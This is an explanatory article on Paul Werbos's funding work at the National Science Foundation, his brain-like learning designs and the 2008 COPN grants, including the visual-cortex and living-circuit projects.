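# Paul Werbos at the National Science Foundation and the COPN program on brain-like learning

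## Who is Paul Werbos, and what did he fund at the National Science Foundation?

Paul Werbos (born 1947) is an American mathematician and machine learning researcher. He worked out an early form of backpropagation, the method now used to train almost all neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, which learns from data by changing the strengths of the connections. From 1988 to 2015 Werbos was a program director in engineering at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government agency that funds basic research, mostly at universities. He spent much of his time there funding research on neural networks and on control systems that use them. In 2007 and 2008 he led a funding topic called Cognitive Optimization and Prediction (COPN), which funded joint research by engineers and neuroscientists on how brains learn. One of its four grants went to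 a team that included Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known researchers in deep learning, which is machine learning with networks of many layers. Werbos later called that grant the birth of the deep learning revolution.

Werbos already had a theory of intelligence when he came to NSF, and knowing it makes most of his choices there easier to understand.

### The 1972 design

In 1972 Werbos gave his PhD committee at Harvard a proposal for a machine that would learn the way a brain does. He described their reaction in Mind Matters News' *The National Science Foundation and Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast interview with the engineer Robert Marks. The committee thought the proposal held enough for a thesis, perhaps too much, and told him to take the part they could understand, which was backpropagation. When he had shown the algorithm to the Harvard control theorist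 Yu-Chi Ho a year or two earlier, Ho had answered "Not in a million years". Werbos proved a theorem to address such doubts. His adviser, the political scientist Karl Deutsch, also proposed a practical test. He asked Werbos to turn Deutsch's own theory into working mathematics, which several earlier students had failed to do. Werbos succeeded and finished the thesis in 1974.

The theorem covers any calculation that runs in ordered steps, of which a neural network is one example. Call the quantities computed along the way z₁, z₂ and so on, with an error E at the end. One wants to know how much E would change if some zᵢ changed slightly, counting every route by which zᵢ affects later steps. Werbos's "chain rule for ordered derivatives" gets the answer by starting at the end and working back:

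∂⁺E/∂zᵢ = ∂E/∂zᵢ + Σ_{j>i} (∂⁺E/∂zⱼ)(∂zⱼ/∂zᵢ)

The derivatives with a plus sign are total effects, and the others are direct effects. When the calculation gets back to zᵢ, it has already computed the total effects of everything later, so each step is a short sum. One backward pass gives the effect of every connection on the error and takes roughly as much computation as running the network once. The program can then adjust all the connections together.

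Others also have claims to the method. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described the same backward calculation in 1970, though not for neural networks. Most researchers learned it from work that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published in 1986. Werbos told Marks that the later version was not an independent rediscovery, but chose not to go into the history.

For Werbos, backpropagation was only ever a component. The full design had three networks, which Werbos (2010), in *Brain-Like Stochastic Search*, listed as a critic, a model of the external world and a network that executes actions. Suppose a machine has to act again and again, and its user has supplied a utility function U that scores each moment. Going for the highest U right now is short-sighted. Dynamic programming, a standard technique in control theory, deals with this by computing a second function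 J, the long-run value of being in a given situation. With the exact J, the machine does best over all future time if at each step it picks the action u that maximizes the expected value of

U(R(t), u(t)) + J(R(t+1))

where R is the machine's estimate of the state of the world. A hard problem about the whole future becomes an easier one about the next moment. The trouble is that computing J exactly costs far too much on large problems. Approximate dynamic programming (ADP), a close relative of reinforcement learning, therefore learns an estimate of J from experience.

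The critic network makes that estimate. The model network learns how the world responds to actions and fills in what the sensors miss. The action network selects what to do. Backpropagation connects the three by working backward from the critic's estimate, through the model, to calculate how a slightly different action would have turned out. The result is passed to the action network.

In a paper from about 1995 on brain-like control, Werbos arranged the known ADP designs in levels. Designs at the lowest levels have a critic and some way of acting on its evaluations, but no model. Level three adds a model, and from level four upward the model also helps train the critic. Werbos called only designs with all three parts "brain-like." He argued that roughly half of the experiments on animal learning concern reward and punishment, while the other half, in the tradition of Pavlov, concern expectations,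 and that a machine without a model has no expectations. The main application he had in mind was adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself as it learns how a machine or process behaves.

### Becoming one of the funders

Werbos went into government because of his experience on a joint Harvard–MIT software project in the 1970s. He found that the main obstacle to doing anything dramatic was that the funding agencies wanted something else. He concluded that if he wanted to change the culture, "I got to become one of the funding agents." A later job reinforced that lesson. From 1979 he built forecasting models at the statistical arm of the Department of Energy, according to AGCI's *Paul Werbos*, a career biography. By his own account, his boss there found money in 1980 for something that sounded like neural networks, told Werbos that he had the right idea but was not the right person,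 and gave the money to Rumelhart's group.

An NSF program director has considerable influence over what research gets done, but does not have full control. He describes the research he wants to fund in his area, chooses outside experts for review panels, and recommends which proposals to fund. The panel discusses and rates the proposals, but he can go against its ranking if he justifies this in writing and his division's management agrees. He needs no outside panel for small exploratory grants called EAGER awards. Werbos says he offered one to Marvin Minsky of MIT, whose 1969 book with Seymour Papert, *Perceptrons*, had helped dry up funding for neural networks. Werbos thought the book's readers had neglected recurrent networks, in which signals loop back, and the grant would have paid for mathematical work on them, but Minsky never followed up.

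Werbos, who has degrees in economics, also had an economic argument for using this discretion to fund long shots. The benefits of high-risk research are spread across so many parties that no single one will pay for it, so it needs pooled money. NSF seems to have hired him partly on that understanding. He started with two programs, one for neural networks and one called Emerging Technologies Initiation, for new areas outside the usual categories. For a few years the deputy director for engineering also sent him "the really crazy stuff", including proposals that sounded like perpetual motion but came with mathematics nobody else could follow.

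The names of his programs changed more often than their content. By 1999 his area was in a program called Control, Networks and Computational Intelligence. A 2004 National Science Foundation page lists him as one of its four directors, responsible for neural networks, learning systems and biologically inspired computation. Later that decade the area became Adaptive and Intelligent Systems, and by 2014 it was part of Energy, Power and Adaptive Systems. His job always extended beyond neural networks. He started a small-business funding topic on fuel cells and electric cars in 1994, helped run a joint program with NASA on solar power from space in 2002, and took on a new area in quantum modeling.

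He retired on 14 February 2015, unhappy with what outside stakeholders had begun asking of the agency. Marks's interview and Mind Matters News' *Paul Werbos*, a shorter episode from the same conversation, both give his time at NSF as 30 years. The dates add up to about 27 years, or 26 counting from 1989, when he arrived full-time according to AGCI.

### How he steered research

Werbos's program descriptions set a long-term goal as well as inviting good work on a list of subjects, which is all that most program descriptions do. In his text for Adaptive and Intelligent Systems, included in *Three brief statements on research strategy to understand the mammalian brain* on his website, he gave the ultimate goal as one all-purpose system that could connect any large set of sensors to any large set of actuators and learn to manage the whole nearly optimally, with at least the general intelligence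 of the smallest mammals. He wrote that no three-year project would achieve this, but that proposals would get priority according to how much they would advance the goal.

Werbos took the same message to particular research communities. In the early 2000s, in *Neural Networks for Control*, he told control theorists that NSF had long wanted more proposals from them and described the problem he wanted solved. A machine receives a stream of observations, a set of controls it can vary, and a utility function. Using only these, it must learn a near-optimal strategy in any reasonably well-behaved environment, on hardware made of billions of simple parallel units. He said he judged proposals by how much the work would shorten the expected time until someone met the full challenge. He wanted each project to take a single big step toward the goal rather than try to reach it in one leap, and he thought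 that much of what the field lacked was general-purpose mathematics.

By 2014 he was asking his reviewers to apply a version of the test themselves. Werbos (2014) reported in *From ADP to the Brain* that in about half of his panels he asked which proposal would do most to bring about "Mouse Level Computational Intelligence", a general learning system at least as capable as a mouse's brain, as soon as possible. The question is unusual for an electrical engineering panel. It had the merit of being explicit, and reviewers could answer as they saw fit, but they had to rank proposals against a target that the program director picked. A sound proposal on power grids that had no bearing on that target would presumably have ranked lower. How often the answers changed a funding decision is unknown.

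Werbos also worked through workshops. He traced ADP as a single field to the first major workshop on neural networks for control, which he dated to 1990. It brought together work that Bernard Widrow, Andrew Barto and Werbos had developed separately. The workshop's book, also called *Neural Networks for Control*, came out that year, and Werbos was one of its three editors. The *Handbook of Intelligent Control* followed in 1992, and for years afterward he referred engineers to its chapters for designs with pseudocode. After a 1994 workshop at NASA's Ames research center, Werbos argued in *Neural Networks for Flight Control* that NASA's long-term missions and the scientific needs of the neural network field fitted together remarkably well.

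### Deep networks and adaptive control

According to the National Science Foundation's search guide, users can search the agency's public award database by program officer, so they can check parts of Werbos's account. The grants that turn up are modest.

Werbos claims to have funded many-layered networks long before computer scientists spoke of deep learning. He told Marks that the money went to "Krishen Kumar", who worked with NASA. The most likely match in National Science Foundation records is an award of $203,471 to the University of Alabama that ran from 1994 to 1998, about $50,000 a year, with Werbos as program officer. Its abstract concerns adaptive systems for uses such as space exploration and robot planning, and its file name is "krish.abs". The recipient was probably the aerospace engineer Kalmanje KrishnaKumar, but the match is based on a name and a subject, so it could be wrong.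 Werbos gave no figures for what the networks achieved.

The evidence on control is better. In his paper of about 1995, Werbos described four groups that had recently built designs at the higher levels of his ladder. The most telling test came from Donald Wunsch and Danil Prokhorov at Texas Tech, who simulated an aircraft landing. The type of conventional controller most common in industry could land the aircraft, as could a level-two critic. When Wunsch and Prokhorov added noise and made the runway 40% shorter, both crashed every time. A level-three design crashed 60% of the time, and they later reported 80% success with designs at levels four and five. John Jameson similarly found that his level-three system could control a simple simulated robot arm whose state it could only partly observe, while his level-two system could not. These were simulations, and Werbos had an obvious stake in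 the ladder, but the comparison is fair because the task stayed the same while the designs changed, and the gains came at the levels his theory predicted.

It is less clear whether NSF paid for these particular results. Werbos wrote that most of the effort in his program had gone into the practical costs and benefits of such designs, but he did not say which groups it supported. One of the four was S. N. Balakrishnan's at the University of Missouri–Rolla, whose missile-interception controller came at least ten times closer to the ideal path than competing methods. NSF records show a $212,219 award to that university from 1996 to 1999, with Werbos as program officer, to analyze how robust neural controllers are, in the hope that engineers would then accept them. The award was probably Balakrishnan's, but it cannot have paid for the missile result because it began after Werbos had reported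 that result.

By the early 2000s the examples had moved beyond simulation. Wunsch, Ronald Harley and Ganesh Venayagamoorthy had used model-based ADP to keep a physical network of turbogenerators running through disturbances much larger than earlier methods could handle. Silvia Ferrari and Robert Stengel had beaten well-tuned classical methods in aircraft control, and a group at Portland State had worked on skidding vehicles, again in simulation. Werbos presented this work as progress in the field and again did not say who had funded it. Lewis and Popa, from one prominent group, acknowledged him directly in *Reinforcement Methods for Autonomous Online Learning of Optimal Robot Behaviors*, which lists "NSF - Paul Werbos" first among their supporters, ahead of the research offices of the Army and the Air Force.

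### The call for brain-like stochastic search

The grants Werbos judged most harshly came from a call he first issued in 1999. Until then, his priorities had been better supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers), better learned models of the world, and ADP. He had hoped these three would be enough to produce good decisions, but by the late 1990s he no longer thought so. Existing methods could handle placing a stone on a Go board, which is a control problem, but choosing where to place it means comparing up to 361 points. Each point may look like the best in its neighborhood, so a learner that only makes small improvements to its current choice will get stuck. He therefore added what he called brain-like stochastic search, among other things, to the program's priorities.

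The task is to maximize or minimize a function U(u, α), where α describes the particular problem and u is a candidate answer. In the traveling salesman problem, for example, α could be the coordinates of 100 cities and u a route that visits them all. Ordinary search methods start over with each new α. Werbos wanted a network that would train on many problems from the same family and learn to generate good candidates for a problem it had not seen, with some randomness so that the candidates varied. He suggested starting either with a method that keeps a population of candidate answers, replacing each answer with a small network that depends on α, or with a single network whose inputs include random numbers and a "temperature", which sets how widely its guesses vary. He said that grant proposals built on his suggestions would get no preference.

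Werbos's interest predated the call. National Science Foundation records show that he handled a $60,001 award to Lehigh University for neural approaches to the traveling salesman problem between 1991 and 1994. After 1999 he made grants to Wunsch, Gursel Serpen and Martin Pelikan. In 2010 he wrote that the three "did not really succeed in addressing it head-on."

That verdict looks fair for the first two, going by what they published. An award from about 2003, very likely Wunsch's, has a National Science Foundation abstract close to what Werbos had asked for. According to the abstract, general-purpose learning systems had never matched methods built specially for the traveling salesman problem, and the project would use more sophisticated networks to narrow the gap. But in *Using Adaptive Resonance Theory and Local Optimization to Divide and Conquer*, Mulder and Wunsch (2003) used a neural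 method only to sort the cities into clusters, and used conventional local search to find the routes. Their method scaled to large problems much better than the standard one but produced somewhat worse routes. It is useful engineering, though it does not appear to learn from one problem how to guess well at the next.

Serpen worked on simultaneous recurrent networks, which Werbos had recommended for this purpose. These networks feed their outputs back in as inputs until they settle on an answer. The 2003 and 2004 publications in University of Toledo's *Theses by Dr. Gursel Serpen* cover how to train such a network, how to choose its starting weights, and when it is stable. Researchers have to answer these questions before attempting the search problem.

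Pelikan's university in St. Louis, UMSL, announced a $446,000 NSF grant for optimization methods that would learn from one problem how to solve similar ones faster, which is very close to what Werbos had wanted. But the money came from NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, not from Werbos's part of the engineering directorate, so this is probably not the grant Werbos had in mind.

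Werbos attributed the shortfall partly to the researchers and partly to the difficulty of the problem. He wrote in 2010 that it is fairly easy to learn how good the answers are near one's current best guess, and harder to learn this across the whole range of possible answers. It is harder still to learn to go straight from the description of a problem to its best answer, because that relationship tends to be less smooth and may involve many more inputs. Most people in the field had stayed with the easy version because it was good enough for their purposes. At an NSF workshop in May 2010, Werbos was still urging researchers to take up the harder version, this time in operations research, where part of the difficulty was finding notation they would recognize.

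## What did the COPN program ask researchers to do?

COPN offered far larger grants than those Werbos had handled in the 1990s. In 2007, the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited teams of engineers and neuroscientists to apply for up to $500,000 a year for four years through a solicitation titled *Emerging Frontiers in Research and Innovation 2008*. A solicitation is the official announcement of a funding topic, with its rules and review criteria. The Emerging Frontiers in Research and Innovation (EFRI) office in NSF's engineering directorate issued it. The office funded risky team projects that suited neither an ordinary grant nor a large research center.

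### The two goals

COPN asked researchers to learn how circuits in vertebrate brains learn to make good decisions and predictions, and to turn that understanding into general-purpose algorithms that could handle hard engineering problems. Researchers had to propose work that would contribute significantly to both goals, which ruled out pure neuroscience as well as machine learning that used the brain only as a metaphor.

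On the brain side, teams had to use real data from neuroscience and include a senior member who had helped collect such data. NSF would not pay for new recording devices for their own sake, or for implants that stimulate living brains. On the engineering side, teams had to test their designs on a difficult benchmark, in simulation or on real hardware. Even the game of Go was acceptable, provided that the model was general, rather than built on expert knowledge of Go, and had a link to biological testing.

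The solicitation gave four examples of suitable work. One concerned the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. A team could study how certain cells there in rats predict the activity of other cells and relearn to do so after damage to the circuit. Another example was to grow several types of neurons on a chip and find out how to "persuade" them to learn tasks an engineer chose.

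NSF compared the long-term goal for brain science to the Newtonian revolution in physics. It did not expect anyone to reach that goal in four years, and said it would judge proposals by how much progress they would make toward it. For the engineering goal, NSF asked whether a project would help to reach it "as soon as possible", a question much like the one Werbos put to his own panels.

COPN excluded symbolic reasoning, empathy and social intelligence, which Werbos regarded as human additions to a learning system that people share with mice. In February 2008, while COPN applicants were preparing their full proposals, the National Academy of Engineering's *21 Century's Grand Engineering Challenges Unveiled* (2008) announced 14 challenges that a committee had chosen at NSF's request, including reverse-engineering the brain. Werbos responded with an essay giving his personal views, in which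 he explained why he wanted to start with the mouse. He included the essay in *Three brief statements on research strategy to understand the mammalian brain*.

In the essay he argued that earlier researchers had started at the wrong level. In the 1960s, a leading AI center had promised NASA a robot, ready for Mars in the 1980s, with an artificial human brain based on language and symbolic reasoning. Some neuroscientists had gone to the other extreme and hoped to find the principles of learning in snails, but much of a snail's behavior turned out to be genetically programmed. Werbos wanted to work on the levels in between, from the crudest fish to the smallest mammal. The six-layer human neocortex, which makes up most of the brain, is almost indistinguishable from a mouse's, so he thought researchers had to understand how it learns before they could really understand language. He also considered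 narrow skills such as chess a dead end for learning about general intelligence.

### Teams, money and review

A systems engineer from a field such as control theory, neural networks or operations research had to lead each team. The team also had to include a neuroscientist and someone who worked on technology for studying neurons or for building massively parallel, brain-like chips. The lead investigator's main post had to be in an engineering department at a US university, and the budget had to pay for the time of at least two colleagues from other disciplines. Nobody could join more than one proposal.

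NSF expected to make about 11 awards, totaling up to $22 million, across COPN and a companion topic on resilient infrastructure. Each team could receive up to $2 million, but NSF warned that not every team would get the maximum.

Applicants sent a one-page letter of intent in September 2007 and a five-page preliminary proposal in October. Outside experts reviewed only the preliminary proposals, and NSF then invited a limited number of teams to submit full proposals by 30 April 2008. Reviewers had eight criteria to consider. Two apply to all NSF proposals: intellectual merit and benefit to society. Two more applied to everything EFRI funded, namely whether the work could produce a major leap in engineering knowledge and whether it could make significant progress on a national need or grand challenge. The remaining four were specific to COPN:

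- progress toward understanding how vertebrate brains learn
- progress in technology toward handling complexity in space or time, or toward brain-like creativity
- compliance with the rules on mixed teams, the engineering benchmark and the other requirements
- an effective plan for managing the project and integrating its parts

NSF published no weights for these criteria, and its staff would also consider balance across scientific fields and regions. But the compliance rule alone would have disqualified an excellent deep learning proposal that had no brain data, which probably helps explain why Ng and LeCun applied together with neuroscientists.

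### Who designed it

According to AGCI's copy of his NSF biography, Werbos "initiated and has led" the topic. But in 2014 he described the announcement as the outcome of extensive discussions across the Engineering Directorate. The solicitation lists six other program directors for COPN, whose areas ranged from biomedical engineering to operations research. One of them, Kenneth Whang, ran a computational neuroscience program in NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems.

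These accounts are compatible, and the solicitation's text suggests that Werbos supplied most of the ideas. His chapter *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*, from about 2006, had listed three capabilities that mammal brains have and existing ADP designs lacked: creativity, managing complexity in space, and managing complexity in time. COPN asked for the same three. The chapter also cites the finding about the rat thalamus and calls the thalamus the "movie screen" of the upper brain, a phrase that reappears in the solicitation.

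### Cognitive optimization and cognitive prediction

The solicitation described the learning task only in words. In his 2014 paper, Werbos gave it a mathematical form:

X(t) = f(X(t−1), u(t−1), E₂(t))

Y(t) = h(X(t), E₁(t))

X is the true state of the world, which the learner cannot observe directly. Y is what it observes, u is what it does, and E₁ and E₂ are random disturbances. The function f determines how the world changes from one moment to the next, and h determines what the learner observes. The learner knows neither f nor h, but it knows a utility function U(Y), which scores its observations, and it has to choose actions that maximize expected utility over time. Cognitive optimization means learning to do this for any f and h from a very broad class.

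Cognitive prediction is the part of the task that concerns how the world behaves. It includes learning f and h, forecasting future observations and estimating the hidden state.

Werbos's favorite illustration was a mouse crossing a field, and some invented numbers show how the parts fit together. Suppose the mouse can cross, which brings 10 units of food now and a 90% chance of survival, or stay where it is, which brings 2 units and a 99% chance. If being alive later is worth 50 units, the choices compare as follows:

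Crossing: 10 + 0.90 × 50 = 55

Staying: 2 + 0.99 × 50 = 51.5

The mouse should cross if being alive later is worth less than about 89, and stay if it is worth more. At 100, for example, crossing scores 100 and staying scores 101. In Werbos's design, the critic network has to learn the value of being alive later from experience, and the model network has to estimate the chances of survival.

The hidden state matters because a field with an owl nearby can look like a safe one. Suppose the mouse heard an owl a minute ago, and this lowers its chance of surviving the crossing to 80%. Crossing then scores only 50, so the mouse should stay even when future life is worth 50. A learner that responds only to what it sees now would still cross. Werbos therefore wanted the critic and action networks to receive a compact estimate of the hidden state, based on past and present observations.

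The example also shows why Werbos objected to control methods that require a guarantee of safety. The mouse has no safe option. Even if it always stays, with a 99% chance of surviving each round, it has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds. The best it can do is weigh the risks, and Werbos thought the same was true of many complex engineering systems.

### Four stages to a mouse

Werbos defined mouse-level computational intelligence by what a system could learn rather than by its size. The system would have to learn to act well in any environment, including unfamiliar ones. He pointed out that some companies claiming to have built the equivalent of a cat's brain had only simulated as many model neurons as a cat has, and that their systems could not solve the problems cats learn to solve. *What is Mind?*, a page on his website, describes intelligence as a staircase on which each level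 is a qualitative advance, as color television was over black and white. His roadmap to mouse-level intelligence has four stages.

The first is vector intelligence. The learner treats X and Y as plain lists of numbers with no special relationships between them, as a forecaster might treat readings from a chemical plant. Werbos divided this stage into steps too, from a single series of numbers up to many interacting, nonlinear variables with long memories. He wanted learners to start from a broad class of models. If the world is simpler than the class allows, the learner is at a disadvantage that shrinks with experience, whereas a learner whose class is too narrow never catches up. The theory was incomplete even for an early step, where the output depends only on current inputs. The statistician Andrew Barron had shown that, when there are many inputs, a standard neural network can approximate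 smooth functions with far fewer parameters than other common methods, but nobody had yet proved that any learning rule was optimal for that case.

Spatial intelligence adds the use of symmetry, which makes much larger problems manageable. Werbos's example was a ZIP code reader that LeCun and colleagues had built at AT&T. They trained one small unit and reused it across the whole image, since a stroke looks the same wherever it appears, and this greatly reduced the number of connections to learn. But the designers had put that symmetry in by hand, and Werbos wanted machines to discover symmetries for themselves. In his 2006 chapter, Werbos wrote the task as finding transformations f_α (unrelated to the f above) for which

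Pr(f_α(x(t+1)) | f_α(x(t))) = Pr(x(t+1) | x(t))

Here x is the learner's observation. For example, if a red square follows a blue circle a quarter of the time on the left, it should also do so a quarter of the time on the right. A learner that uses this rule can turn each experience into several training examples.

At the temporal stage, the learner handles decisions on different time scales. Moving a muscle has consequences within a second, but choosing a college, Werbos's example, shapes years of later actions. His solution was a modified version of the Bellman equation, which defines the long-run value J in dynamic programming. He had hoped to fund more of this work but found that many practical applications required the first two stages. At the creative stage, the learner solves the problem from his 1999 call, which was to search among many options that each look better than the options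 close to them. The learner would map possible decisions with the same ability it uses to map physical space.

The roadmap came from a 2009 paper. Live Science's *ScienceLives*, a profile produced with NSF, described the paper as a guide to building systems that learn, imagine and create as well as a mammal's brain. In 2014 Werbos thought that the first stage, vector intelligence, would take another 20 to 25 years or more at the current rate, and that "we will be lucky" to complete all four stages within a century.

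These forecasts mix two standards. The target is a machine that learns as well as a mouse, but the dates are for "full, optimal" learning machines, and Werbos wanted theorems for the first stage. No theorem guarantees how well a mouse's brain learns, and Werbos held that brains only approximate the best strategy because their computing resources are limited. Engineers could therefore match the mouse long before they met his mathematical standard.

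### Is universal learning possible?

Some theorists object that the target is impossible in principle, based on the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s. According to these theorems, when all possible problems are equally likely, no learning method does better on average than any other. For example, if 1111 and 1110 are equally likely, a learner that has seen the digits 1, 1, 1 can do no better than guess the next one.

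Werbos replied that the brain is living proof that some kind of universal learning is possible. He also had a more formal answer, which was to drop the assumption that all problems are equally likely. One can instead give each possible world a probability proportional to

e^(−kC(f, h))

where C is the number of symbols needed to write f and h as a computer program, and k is a constant. Simple worlds are then more likely than complicated ones, and 1 becomes the better guess. The choice of programming language matters little, because switching languages adds at most a fixed number of symbols. Such a distribution is known as a Solomonoff prior, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff.

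Earlier work supports the formal answer. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some methods do beat others under a Solomonoff prior, although the advantage may be small. However, no computer can calculate the prior exactly. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulates, but that the approximations a computer can run do not always converge. A practical learner therefore loses part of what made the prior universal. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that the analysis of computable predictors runs into Gödel incompleteness beyond a moderate level of complexity, which limits what mathematics can prove about them.

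This is a problem for Werbos's hope of theorems within 25 years. He accepted that proofs with Solomonoff priors were hard to get, so he proposed working with smooth functions, where proofs should be easier. But a learner that is optimal for smooth functions is less universal than the one he started with. His appeal to the brain has a similar limit. The brain shows that one system can learn a great deal in the kind of world where brains evolved. That is enough for engineering, but it is little evidence that a system can learn in "any environment".

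### How today's AI compares

AI has since overcome several of the difficulties that Werbos described. In 2014 he complained that some researchers could not train a usable value function with 30 inputs, while a mouse handles thousands or millions. Neural networks now routinely learn from images and video with millions of inputs. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its successor MuZero learned to play Go, chess and video games using a learned value function, model and policy, which are similar to Werbos's three networks. Neither system was linked to biological testing, as COPN required.

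Language models are a harder case for his strategy. They learn by predicting the next piece of text, which is a form of cognitive prediction, and by 2026 they could do mathematics and programming at a level few people reach. Werbos expected engineers to build mouse-like intelligence before reaching such abilities, but they reached them without it. However, COPN only called mouse-like intelligence a prerequisite for *understanding* human intelligence, and that claim could still be right. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun, one of COPN's grantees, told an audience in April 2026 that language models are not the future and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach. That is a prediction about the method's limits, and language models have already gone well past what many skeptics expected.

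Werbos's definition also requires one system to learn from its own experience in unfamiliar surroundings about as well as a mouse does. An experiment similar to his example of the field suggests that some AI systems still fall short. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared real mice with reinforcement learning agents in an arena with obstacles and a predator that blasted them with air. The main agent, TDMPC-2, which plans with a learned model of its world, typically needed several blasts before it began to avoid the predator, while mice avoided it after one. The mice also waited and watched near the entrance, walls and obstacles, while the agents took direct routes and on average explored only 21.3% of the space.

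If the agents' utility function put little value on avoiding the predator, heading straight for the goal could be the right choice rather than a failure of learning, as it was for the mouse whose future was worth 50. The difference in learning speed is more informative, although a mouse starts with instincts and a lifetime of experience and the agent starts with neither. Mice can also use what they learned in one task to help with another. *Adaptive Intelligence* (2024), a review of what AI could take from animal learning, describes animals that learned to visit four goals in order on a small grid maze, in a series of tasks that moved the rewards but kept the underlying structure.

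COPN's goal of understanding the brain remains far off. In August 2025, the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Inventing the Future* still ranked a deep, mechanistic understanding of the human brain among the greatest challenges of this generation. Some evidence also suggests that COPN's two goals can conflict. In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) described their winning entries in Mouse vs. AI, a 2025 contest on visual foraging. A small network with two convolutional layers scored 95.4% on coping with visual changes, but deeper networks did better on a separate test of similarity to a biological visual system.

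## What did the four COPN projects attempt, and what came of them?

In October 2008 NSF announced 12 grants from its EFRI office, worth $23,779,056 over four years. Eight were for infrastructure and four for COPN. According to NSF's *ENG/EFRI FY 2008 Awards Announcement*, the COPN teams would test how the visual cortex learns, record from living neural circuits and train them, find out how the brain controls the hand, and use cultured brain cells to help manage a power grid.

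The COPN grants were worth about $2 million each. The power grid team received $2,053,923, according to Grantome, a website that copies federal grant records. The hand project received $2 million over four years, according to the University of Southern California's announcement (Mankin, 2008). The average for all 12 grants was $1.98 million, so the other two COPN teams probably received close to $2 million each.

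COPN required every team to contribute to both brain science and technology. All four teams produced or reported something useful, but none is known to have carried out its whole plan.

### Does the visual cortex learn from feedback?

Cells in the early stages of the visual cortex respond to simple features such as edges, and cells in later stages respond to more complicated shapes and objects. Andrew Ng of Stanford, Yann LeCun of New York University, Ed Boyden of MIT and Yang Dan of Berkeley wanted to know how the early stages change when an animal learns to recognize something, and in particular whether they need information from the later stages to do so.

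In an artificial network trained by backpropagation, they do. Most mathematical models of learning in the brain assumed that they do not, and that each connection changes in response to signals available on the spot. The difference shows up in the rules for changing a connection of strength w:

Local rule: Δw = η x y

Backpropagation: Δw = −η x δ

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and η sets the speed of learning. The quantity δ measures how much the network's final error would rise if the receiving neuron got slightly more input. Both x and y are available at the connection itself, but δ depends on everything that happens further along in the network.

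Suppose a network is given a picture of a cat. Two connections each have x = 1 and y = 1, and η is 0.1. The local rule strengthens both by 0.1 because their x and y values are the same. But if the first connection's receiving neuron pushes the network toward the answer "cat" (δ = −0.5) and the second's pushes it toward "dog" (δ = 0.5), backpropagation strengthens the first connection by 0.05 and weakens the second by 0.05.

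The team proposed "decisive experiments" on whether learning in the cortex is purely local. According to the abstract on Grantome, many engineers and more classical systems neuroscientists already thought the local assumption was obviously false, but it would take firm evidence to encourage new kinds of brain models. The opposite result would have been just as valuable, because engineers would want to know how local learning could produce such good vision.

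One test is to switch off the signals returning from higher areas while an animal learns and check whether the early cells still change. This requires a fast, reliable switch, which Boyden's laboratory built. In *High-performance genetically targetable optical neural silencing by light-driven proton pumps* (2010), Chow, Han and colleagues put a gene called Arch, from the microbe *Halorubrum sodomense*, into neurons. The gene's protein pumps protons out of the cell when light hits it, which makes the cell much less likely to fire. The protein silenced nearly 100% of the activity in the targeted neurons. Related pumps respond to other colors, so an experimenter could in principle silence two groups of cells separately.

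Boyden acknowledged the COPN grant in that paper, along with a New Innovator Award from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other funding. The grant was a small part of a large effort. A later chapter, *Genetically encoded molecular tools for light-driven silencing of targeted neurons*, lists the COPN grant after seven NIH grants.

Arch was a contribution to neuroscience, but it was only a tool for doing the experiment. Even a successful silencing experiment might not have been decisive. Signals from higher areas also carry information about attention and context, so an animal that learned badly without them might have been paying less attention. To show that the cortex does something like backpropagation, the team would have had to show that these signals determine whether individual connections strengthen or weaken. Neurotree's *Yann LeCun* lists the grant as running until 2014,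 but the grant does not appear to have produced an experiment that settled the question, which neuroscientists were still debating years later.

On COPN's terms, the neuroscience half of the project did more to improve ways of studying the brain than to advance understanding of how brains learn. The gain in technology would have to come from the grant's machine learning papers, on which Werbos later based his claims about deep learning.

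### Recording from living circuits and training them

Russ Tedrake of MIT, best known as a roboticist, led a team with Alexandre Megretski and Sebastian Seung of MIT and Hongkun Park of Harvard. Their first problem was how to record from inside many cells of a circuit at once, which would help them understand it. The standard instrument, the patch clamp, is a thin glass tube that an experimenter attaches to a single cell. It can pick up the faint signals that the cell receives from its neighbors, but Burrows points out in *Up-close and personal with neuronal networks* that the technique can measure only about 10 cells in parallel. The team wanted to build a flat chip that could detect such signals in hundreds of cells.

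They also planned to make simplified models of living circuits and to train the circuits on benchmark problems from advanced robotics. The plan was close to the solicitation's example of neurons on a chip.

The clearest results concern the models. *Convex Optimization In Identification Of Stable Non-Linear State Space Models* (Tobenkin, Manchester and colleagues, 2010) addresses how to turn recordings into equations that reproduce them. Choosing the equations that best predict the next moment takes little computation, but it often goes wrong over longer periods because small errors build up. Suppose a quantity shrinks by 1% at each step, while the model has it growing by 1%. The model's prediction for the next step is off by only about 2%, but after 100 steps the real quantity has fallen to 37% of its starting value and the model's prediction has risen to 270%.

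The alternative is to fit the whole run at once, by minimizing

Σ |ỹ(t) − y(t)|²

where ỹ(t) is what the researchers recorded at time t and y(t) is what the model produces when it runs on its own from the start. That is the right thing to minimize, but the search for the best equations can easily get stuck on a poor answer. Tobenkin and colleagues instead minimized an upper bound on this sum. They chose a bound that is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, so a computer can reliably find the lowest point. If the bound is small, the error over the whole run must be small too. The method can also guarantee that the model is stable, in the sense that two runs with the same input end up agreeing even if they start differently.

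They tried this on a live rat neuron, injecting 27 varying currents and modeling the cell's voltage just after it fired. They kept half of the 22 recorded spikes for testing. On the test data, a nonlinear model fitted by the less computationally demanding method diverged from the recording, and a linear model missed both the steep drop after a spike and the longer-term behavior. The new method did better than both.

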